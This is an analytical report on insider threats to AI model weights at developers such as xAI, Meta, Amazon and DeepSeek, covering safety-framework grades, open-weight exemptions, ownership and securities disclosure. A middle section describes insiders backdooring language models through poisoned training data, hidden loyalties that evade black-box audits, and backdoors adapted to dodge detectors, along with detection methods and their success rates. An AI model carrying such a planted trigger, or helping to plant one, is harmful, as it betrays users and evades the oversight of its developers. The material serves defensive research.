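xAI's fall is harder to explain by anything xAI wrote. The experts graded its framework of August 2025 in both editions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) confirms for the winter one. They gave the same text a D+ in December and a D in July. xAI had in fact replaced that text by the end of 2025, so the second grade was for a document no longer in force. The current version, which names insiders as a threat and cites an outside audit, took effect four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

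xAI also lost credit by not answering the survey. The company may still log internal use, as it told the institute in 2025, but this time the experts didn't have its word for it.

Stricter marking may also explain some of the fall. xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all went from a D to an F on governance between the two editions. Harsher grading by the experts, or a new panel member who changed the average, is a more likely explanation than three companies on two continents all getting worse in the same six months.

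SaferAI's scores changed less. It gave Meta 22% and xAI 18% earlier in 2025, then slightly lower scores to both in December. xAI had removed specific danger thresholds when it finalized its draft framework, and Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds.

Meta's score in Stanford's index fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, partly because it released Llama 4 without the kind of long technical report it had published for Llama 3. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added new indicators and required more detail for several old ones, so Meta would have lost some points even if it had published as much as before.

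## Whether releasing weights makes insider controls irrelevant

If anyone can download a model, nobody needs to bribe an employee to get it. If Z.ai let only 20 people copy GLM-5.2, the rule would protect nothing, because the same files have been online since June 2026. Access limits also cost money and slow research down. On this view, a developer that publishes its weights is right to spend its security budget elsewhere and isn't at fault for saying nothing about insider access.

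The argument also applies to some closed models. Suppose an Amazon engineer stole a model weaker than Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot gives away. The theft might hurt Amazon, but it would hardly make the world more dangerous, because anyone could already download a better model for free.

Releasing weights makes insider controls irrelevant for copies of a finished, published model, and RAND takes the same view. This reasoning applies much less to models that haven't been released yet, and not at all to an insider who tampers with the weights before release.

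### How the EU code exempts weaker models

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) turns the argument into a rule. It exempts a model from all the security measures if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights the public can download. For any other model, the measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The exact wording has some consequences that are easy to miss:

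- The downloadable model can come from any company. When Moonshot releases a stronger model, Amazon may no longer have to protect some of its own.
- A model that only equals the best downloadable one isn't inferior to it, so the measures still apply.
- Planning to publish is no excuse. A signatory about to release the world's best open-weight model must protect it until the day of release.
- The exemption comes with no method for comparing models, and a model could be worse than Kimi K3 at most tasks but better at biology. Elsewhere the code explains how to show that one model is as safe as another, using tests of both general and dangerous abilities, but the exemption doesn't refer to that method.

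The exemption is hardest to justify for sabotage. Among other measures, it removes a check of training data for signs of tampering, which has little to do with theft. Millions of people might use a model slightly weaker than Kimi K3, and if an insider had planted something harmful in it, the existence of a better free model wouldn't protect them. Perhaps the drafters thought weaker models were unlikely to cause harm on the scale the code is meant to prevent.

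METR repeats the exemption in its template for company frameworks. A developer that adopted the template could therefore promise to limit unmonitored access to its weights even if the promise covered none of its models. The template also rules out releasing the weights of a model that could substantially help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, so a developer that followed it would eventually have to stop publishing its best models.

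### Who still releases their best models

How many models the exemption covers depends on which developers keep releasing strong ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, contrasted American companies, which keep even their trailing models closed, with China, which "apparently shares its best with everyone". That is too simple for both countries:

| Developer | Release practice |
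|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published the weights of V4 |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K3 |
| Z.ai | Published GLM-5.2 |
| MiniMax | Published M2 in 2025 |
| Alibaba | Publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of the largest closed |
| ByteDance | Keeps its main Doubao models closed; published a smaller model, Seed-OSS, in 2025 |
| Tencent | Has published some Hunyuan models and kept others closed |
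| Meta | Published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed |
| xAI | Published Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025, the second after newer models had replaced it |
| Microsoft | Has published its small Phi models; sells MAI-Thinking-1 as a service |
| Amazon | Sells its Nova models as a service |

Even for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, outsiders can't tell whether the published model is the best one the company has.

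The Chinese companies may also have to restrict their releases. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought new regulation might be imminent, as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the leading ones. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead it to restrict releases, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the internet so closely.

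If Beijing restricted releases, a developer used to giving its models away would have weights worth stealing. It would need access lists, approvals, and ways for researchers to run a model without copying it, all of which take time to build.

### What an open-weight developer still keeps private

Every open-weight model is closed until its release, and a copy stolen before then is as useful as a stolen copy of any closed model. Most developers don't commit to a release date, so nobody can be sure beforehand that the model will come out at all.

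Some models are never released. A developer can train a large "teacher" model and use its answers to train smaller ones for release. Meta did this in April 2025, when it published two Llama 4 models that had learned partly from a much larger one called Behemoth. Meta announced Behemoth but didn't publish its weights. Judging Meta's need for security only by the models it released would therefore have left out its most valuable one.

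Private fine-tunes stay sensitive too, especially if a developer trained them on confidential data, as xAI seems to have done with data from SpaceX and Tesla. A helpful-only version is the most dangerous version to lose before release, but it loses most of its value to a thief once the ordinary weights are public, because anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards fairly cheaply.

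After a developer releases a model's weights, its training methods may be the most valuable secret it has left. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained eight months of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with half the computing power it would otherwise need.

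Published weights reveal some of these methods, such as the model's architecture, but much less about how the developer chose its training data or which approaches it tried and abandoned. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The released weights don't include what its staff learned from those experiments, although DeepSeek has described many of its methods in technical reports.

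Limits on copying files do little to protect this kind of knowledge, because an engineer can pass it on in conversation. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know a whole method. Still, fewer thieves could use a stolen method than a stolen model, because they would need enough chips, data and engineers to train their own model, or a buyer who had them.

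Insiders also have easier access to computing power. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and a developer's employees have that hardware at work. Running thousands of copies of Kimi K3 overnight to search for software flaws would be much easier for someone inside Moonshot than for an outsider. Outsiders can rent the machines, but they have to pay for them, and the cloud company has a record of who rented them. The equivalent record inside Moonshot would be a log of internal use.

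### Tampering before release

Open release makes tampering more serious. An engineer might train a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can replace it within a day or so of finding the problem. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't make anyone switch.

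Many users also fine-tune a downloaded model and share the result, and a backdoor may survive the fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic research in which several safety training methods failed to remove backdoors.

An insider can do this without permission to read the weights, since adding examples to the training data can be enough. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a finding that around 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A company could limit access to its weights to five people while hundreds could still add a file to its training data.

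Publishing a model also creates a new kind of insider, the person who uploads it. Whoever controls the company's account on a download site could replace the files with altered ones, or hide malware in them that runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code, which Microsoft treats as a separate danger from backdoors in the weights. A company can publish a fingerprint of the correct files so users can check for replacements, but the fingerprint will still match if an insider tampered with the model during training.

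One advantage of open release is that outsiders can examine the weights. Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that works only when the user has the model's files, so nobody outside Amazon could run it on a Nova model.

### How well researchers can find hidden behaviour

The evidence so far comes mostly from models in which researchers planted the behaviour. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. It first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for short phrases that stand out, and tests whether the model's attention mechanism concentrates on each phrase and whether the phrase makes the model's answers unusually predictable.

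*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about 5% of the time. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and recommends it as only one of several defences.

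A hidden loyalty is harder to find than a fixed reply. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views. Audits through conversation alone found nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and they rarely worked even then. Real attackers might not do as well, since the loyalty appeared less reliably in unfamiliar conversations. But an auditor who didn't know whom the model favoured would have many possible politicians, companies and governments to test.

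Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data picked out planted examples, though the numbers were very small and a more careful attacker might disguise its planted examples. Usually only the developer can make this check, because companies that publish weights seldom publish the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a larger set of 56 models, with most of the analysis done on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

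These figures probably overstate the investigator's ability, because it started with the information that there was something to find. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Most of the tool's benefit disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

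Tools that look inside the model, which need the weights, did worse overall than the best ways of questioning it, so outsiders' access to the weights may help less than one would hope. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), however, describes a newer tool, a small add-on to the weights that gets a model to report what it learned in training. It reached 59% on the same set of models, against 53% for the next-best method in that comparison.

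*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. That matters less here, since an insider's backdoor would also be planted. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a method that doesn't require knowing what to look for:

1. Take a public model believed to be clean.
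2. Train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger.
3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for those where they still differ.

Prompts related to the trigger tended to stand out, even when they didn't match it exactly. In one test, the suspect model reacted to obsessive fans of Harry Potter, and the largest differences appeared on prompts related to that subject. But the researchers made sure the wider set included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which they expected any large collection to contain. A defender whose collection lacked such prompts might see nothing. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. A developer could use a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering, if it kept one that the insider couldn't alter.

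Insiders are especially hard to defend against because they may know which tests the company runs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but the detection rules failed against backdoors adapted to evade them. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to evade their own method but couldn't without weakening the backdoor. That result is more encouraging, but they tested only one kind of evasion on a small model.

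An insider could also plant a backdoor earlier than most of these tests assume, since researchers usually plant theirs by fine-tuning a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found signs that a trigger planted during pretraining, the first stage of training on text, may work through the same parts of the model that process ordinary language. If so, a detection method that looks for unusual activity could miss it.

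A developer would therefore be unwise to publish a model just because a scan found no hidden behaviour. The developer can record every change to the training data and have a second person approve each one without guessing what the hidden behaviour might be.

### A worked example

Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0. In one case, it publishes the weights on day 120. In the other, it never publishes them, but another developer releases an equally good open-weight model on day 300. All the numbers here are invented.

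Outsiders have to wait until day 120 in the open case and day 300 in the closed one, so an employee who copies the weights on day 30 gets a head start of 90 days in the first case and 270 in the second. Publishing the model therefore shortens the period in which controls on copying matter by 60%, from 300 days to 120. The controls still matter during those first 120 days, when a stolen copy would be most useful to hackers.

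Controls on use stay useful for longer. Say the company can run 5,000 copies of the model at once, while a typical outsider can afford ten. An employee who secretly takes over 500 copies on day 150 has 50 times as much capacity as that outsider, even though both have the same weights. The company would miss this if it stopped logging internal use on the day of release.

For tampering, the comparison is less one-sided. Suppose an engineer plants a backdoor shortly before day 0 and someone discovers it on day 200. If the model is closed, the company replaces it on its own servers, which fixes the problem for every customer. If the model is open, 100,000 people have already downloaded it, and 40,000 tampered copies remain in use if 60% of those people switch to a corrected version. But outsiders have had 80 days to examine the open model. If the model were closed and only the company's staff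 were looking, they might not have found the backdoor until day 500, or ever.

### Which of the eight questions still matter

All eight questions apply in full until the day of release. After that, for the published model, they matter to different degrees:

| Question | After release |
|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | Hardly matters, since anyone can |
| Second approver? | No longer matters for copying; still matters for changes to the company's own service and to the published files |
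| Logs of access to weights? | Records of who read them lose their use; records of who changed them may be the only way to trace a backdoor |
| Logs of internal use? | Still matter, because staff have far more computing power than most outsiders |
| Helpful-only models? | Matter much less, since outsiders can make their own |
| Cloud staff? | Can no longer steal anything of value in the weights, but could still alter the service or read users' conversations |
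| Exceptions? | Still matter, because a senior executive could order a hidden change |
| Outside checks? | Easier for the weights; no easier for the training data or the logs |

For an open-weight developer, the number of people who can read the weights is mostly useful for assessing the security of its next model. People who download the current model would learn more about their own risk from the number who can change the training data, alter the final weights or upload the files. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai don't appear to have published either number.

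## How ownership and company structure change what a disclosure is worth

The meaning of "only authorised staff can reach the weights" depends on whether a company has 200 employees or 200,000. Six of the developers compared here are parts of large companies, xAI belongs to a group that Elon Musk controls, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are smaller companies that mainly build models.

| Developer | Ownership | Stock market filings |
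|---|---|---|
| Meta | Public company; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | US annual reports |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Public companies with no controlling shareholder | US annual reports |
| Alibaba | Public company; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Annual reports in Hong Kong and the US |
| Tencent | Public company | Hong Kong annual reports |
| ByteDance | Private; founders, staff and outside investors | None |
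| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which Musk controls | SpaceX's US prospectus |
| DeepSeek | Private; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control | None yet; reportedly preparing to list |
| Moonshot | Private at last report; Alibaba is a large investor | None |

DeepSeek's ownership changed most in 2026. Liang launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It has since raised outside money twice. The second round reportedly brought in about 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion), 27% of it from state investors.

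The new investors have little formal power. According to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), 31 of them invested through a partnership, and Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages it. Tencent, which builds competing models, contributed about 9.6% of the partnership's capital. If the partnership received all the new shares, it holds about 17% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's investment in this round amounts to less than 2% of the company. A stake that small wouldn't normally give Tencent's engineers access to DeepSeek's weights.

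Alibaba said in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot. Later investment has presumably reduced that share.

### AI divisions of large companies

Microsoft and Amazon had security departments that screened staff, managed laptops and investigated suspicious downloads long before they had language models, so a new AI team could use controls that a start-up would have to build. The investigators also usually work outside the AI division. Someone who reports to a chief security officer can question a researcher favoured by the head of AI with less fear of losing their own job.

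The drawback, as Amazon's appendix shows, is that documents about company-wide controls can leave out who may run an unreleased model.

Large companies also have more reasons to give staff access to a model. Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Muse Spark powers the assistant in the Meta AI app. Both product teams and researchers therefore need to test it. Weiss also reports that Meta created an Applied AI unit in March 2026 and moved engineers into it to help collect data. If that data goes into training, some of these engineers could tamper with a model without being able to read its weights.

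The chance that someone will misuse a model rises with the number of people who have access to it. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one person in 10,000 with access would seriously misuse it in any year, and that people act independently. If 50 people have access, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 0.5%. If 20,000 have access, it is about 86%. Most people who can use a model can't copy it, but a company could guard its weights well and still have good reason to expect misuse of its internal chat tool.

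Reorganisations add to the problem because people often keep permissions from their old jobs. Meta completely reorganised its AI teams after it hired Alexandr Wang in 2025, but it doesn't state in its framework how quickly people lose access when they change teams.

### xAI and Musk's other companies

xAI used to be one of several separate companies under Musk. It bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus from June. Tesla remains a separate company with its own shareholders, though it has an agreement with SpaceX to work on a chip factory.

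These deals changed who counts as an insider, even if nobody's permissions changed. In 2025, a SpaceX engineer using an unreleased Grok model would have been an employee of another company. The same engineer now works for xAI's parent, so this could count as internal use. A Tesla engineer would still formally be an outsider. xAI's framework states that access depends on a person's role, but does not specify whether someone at SpaceX or Tesla can have a role that grants access.

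The question is practical because one of xAI's leaked keys opened models apparently tuned on SpaceX and Tesla data, and staff at those companies presumably used some of them. The group is also still changing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes SpaceX as saying its AI work continues to involve "changes in personnel" and "infrastructure-sharing arrangements". With each change, someone has to decide which accounts to open and close.

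SpaceX may improve xAI's security practices. As a military contractor, it has to meet the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification rules. For many contractors, that means complying with NIST 800-171, the standard xAI says its own controls are based on. But the certification covers systems that handle government information, and Grok's weights may be stored on other systems.

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and the prospectus says he will control the election of its directors. Staff rules might not constrain an owner, because the people who enforce them work for that owner.

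### Smaller developers

A small developer can manage with fewer written rules. RAND's caps for SL3 allow up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights. That is half the staff of a developer with 200 employees, but one in 700 at a developer with 70,000. Colleagues in a small team also know what everyone is working on and may notice someone copying files they don't need. DeepSeek and Moonshot may be silent partly because they never wrote a policy to publish.

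Small teams find it hard to separate duties. The engineer who runs the storage system may also be the person who reads its logs. If only two people understand the training cluster, a manager can't easily suspend one of them on suspicion during a training run. A two-person rule is also weaker when the two have worked together for years and approve each other's requests out of habit.

DeepSeek may soon outgrow this way of working, because it has enough new money to hire many people the founders don't know, and informal trust works badly among strangers. 刘 cites market reports that the company plans to file a prospectus for Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026. Applicants have to name their core technical staff and say how many researchers they employ. This wouldn't show who can copy a model, but it would give outsiders a rough idea of how many people might be able to. The Hong Kong prospectuses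 of Z.ai and MiniMax provide similarly indirect evidence.

### What companies tell investors

Companies with shares on the US market also describe their security to investors. Since late 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required their annual reports to explain how they manage serious cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work. This applies to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and to Alibaba in its American filing. A company can comply by describing its processes and responsible managers, without mentioning model weights. Meta's annual reports have long listed mistakes and misconduct by employees and contractors among the threats to its data, but that warning could apply to almost any large company.

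SpaceX addresses insider access more directly in its draft prospectus, which names insiders among the people who might attack its systems and lists "source code, model weights, and other assets" as property that its AI work puts at risk. The company also says attackers "in some cases succeed" in getting unauthorised access to its systems or its suppliers'. The passage covers rockets, satellites and AI together, so readers can't tell whether any attacker has accessed Grok's weights.

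A safety framework tends to overstate a company's security, while a prospectus tends to understate it. In its framework, xAI wants to reassure regulators and customers that it is guarding its weights. In the prospectus, SpaceX wants to prevent investors from later complaining that they weren't warned, so it says it can give "no assurance" that its controls will detect attacks promptly. Both statements can be true, and neither is evidence of how secure the weights are or whether any have been stolen.

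SpaceX was more specific about risks that investors could easily check in public records, such as investigations and laws. US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, as a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post explained, and SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. It also named the EU, California and New York AI laws as risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Investors have no similar public record of how many engineers can copy Grok.

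Liability makes a specific statement in these filings more valuable than the same statement in a framework. The penalties under California's SB 53 are small for large companies, and investors can't sue under it. Shareholders can bring securities cases themselves, and their losses can run into billions. If a prospectus contains a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, people who bought the shares generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but for an annual report they usually have to show intent or recklessness.

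In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. A company that knew an employee had taken its model weights could face similar charges if it told investors only that such a theft "could" occur.

The other case concerned SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. The security statement on its website promised role-based access and least privilege, but the SEC alleged that the company gave many employees administrator rights they didn't need. In 2024 a judge threw out most of the case but let the fraud claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. Still, the ruling suggests that a public company's safety framework could expose it to a securities claim even if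 it never files the framework with the SEC.

Like the state laws, securities law can reward vague disclosures, because courts often treat phrases such as "appropriate security" as too general to mislead an investor.

Investors also only need to know about things that could affect the value of their shares. If an employee stole an Amazon model that cost $1 billion to train, that cost would be less than half a percent of the $220 billion Amazon forecasts for capital spending in 2026. Amazon might reasonably decide that the theft wasn't important to investors, however dangerous the model was. For a company like Moonshot, losing its best unreleased model could threaten the business. Securities law would therefore reveal the most about smaller developers, but most of them aren't subject to it in the US.

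When an incident is serious enough, the law can make a company disclose it quickly. A company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This applies even if nobody was injured, whereas the California and New York laws require an injury before a company has to report stolen weights. In January 2024 Microsoft reported to the SEC that hackers had read senior executives' email. In March it added that they had used what they found to get into some of its source code repositories. Microsoft's safety framework, written a year later, doesn't mention the episode.

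### When Amazon matters more as a host

Amazon cut back its own models in 2026. In July, Business Insider reported that the company had put Nova Premier and several other models into "keep the lights on" mode, maintaining them with little new development. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) gave 14 September as Premier's end-of-life date. According to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, Amazon also cut AI jobs and closed its AGI Lab, a research group less than two years old. It moved people and computing power to a team called Frontier Model Research.

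Amazon released that team's new model, Ergo, on 1 December, joining the companies that let anyone download the weights of a leading model. Herrera (2026) reports in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, but that Amazon's main value to the AI industry has been as a host for companies such as Anthropic.

Amazon's test results show why its hosting matters more for insider theft than Ergo does. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on private software tasks from its businesses. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, more than any other open-weight model in the comparison, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 80.8%. On a set of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%.

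Amazon runs Claude models for Anthropic. It has also announced that it will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026). An insider at Amazon would have little reason to steal Ergo, which is free, and much more reason to steal the models Amazon runs for other companies. So outsiders can now learn more about the risk of theft from Amazon's documents on Nitro and Mantle, the systems meant to keep its operators out, than from its safety framework.

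A company's disclosures as a host generally matter more than its disclosures as a developer if it runs other developers' closed models and losing them would be more dangerous than losing any secret model of its own. This is probably true of Microsoft too, because it has access to OpenAI's models. It isn't true of Meta, because the models Meta has to protect are its own Muse models. SpaceX has to protect both Grok and the copies of Claude on machines it rents to Anthropic, so readers need both kinds of disclosure from it.

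Amazon's two roles also overlap. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of its models, also runs its chip business. He said Amazon would tune other models for its newest chip, "whether those built by Amazon or by our partners" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Engineers who tune a partner's model may need to know a lot about how it is built, but they may not need its real weights, because they can often measure speed with random numbers instead. Amazon could reassure its partners by saying whether these engineers also work on Ergo and whether they ever handle a partner's actual weights.

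Amazon's role as a developer would matter more again if Frontier Model Research built a model much stronger than Ergo and kept it private. The main public document on insider access to that model would be Amazon's February 2025 framework, which Amazon told the OECD it uses to assess risks in Nova models. The framework presumably also covers Ergo and its successors, but METR's outside evaluation was of Nova Premier, which Amazon scheduled for retirement in September.
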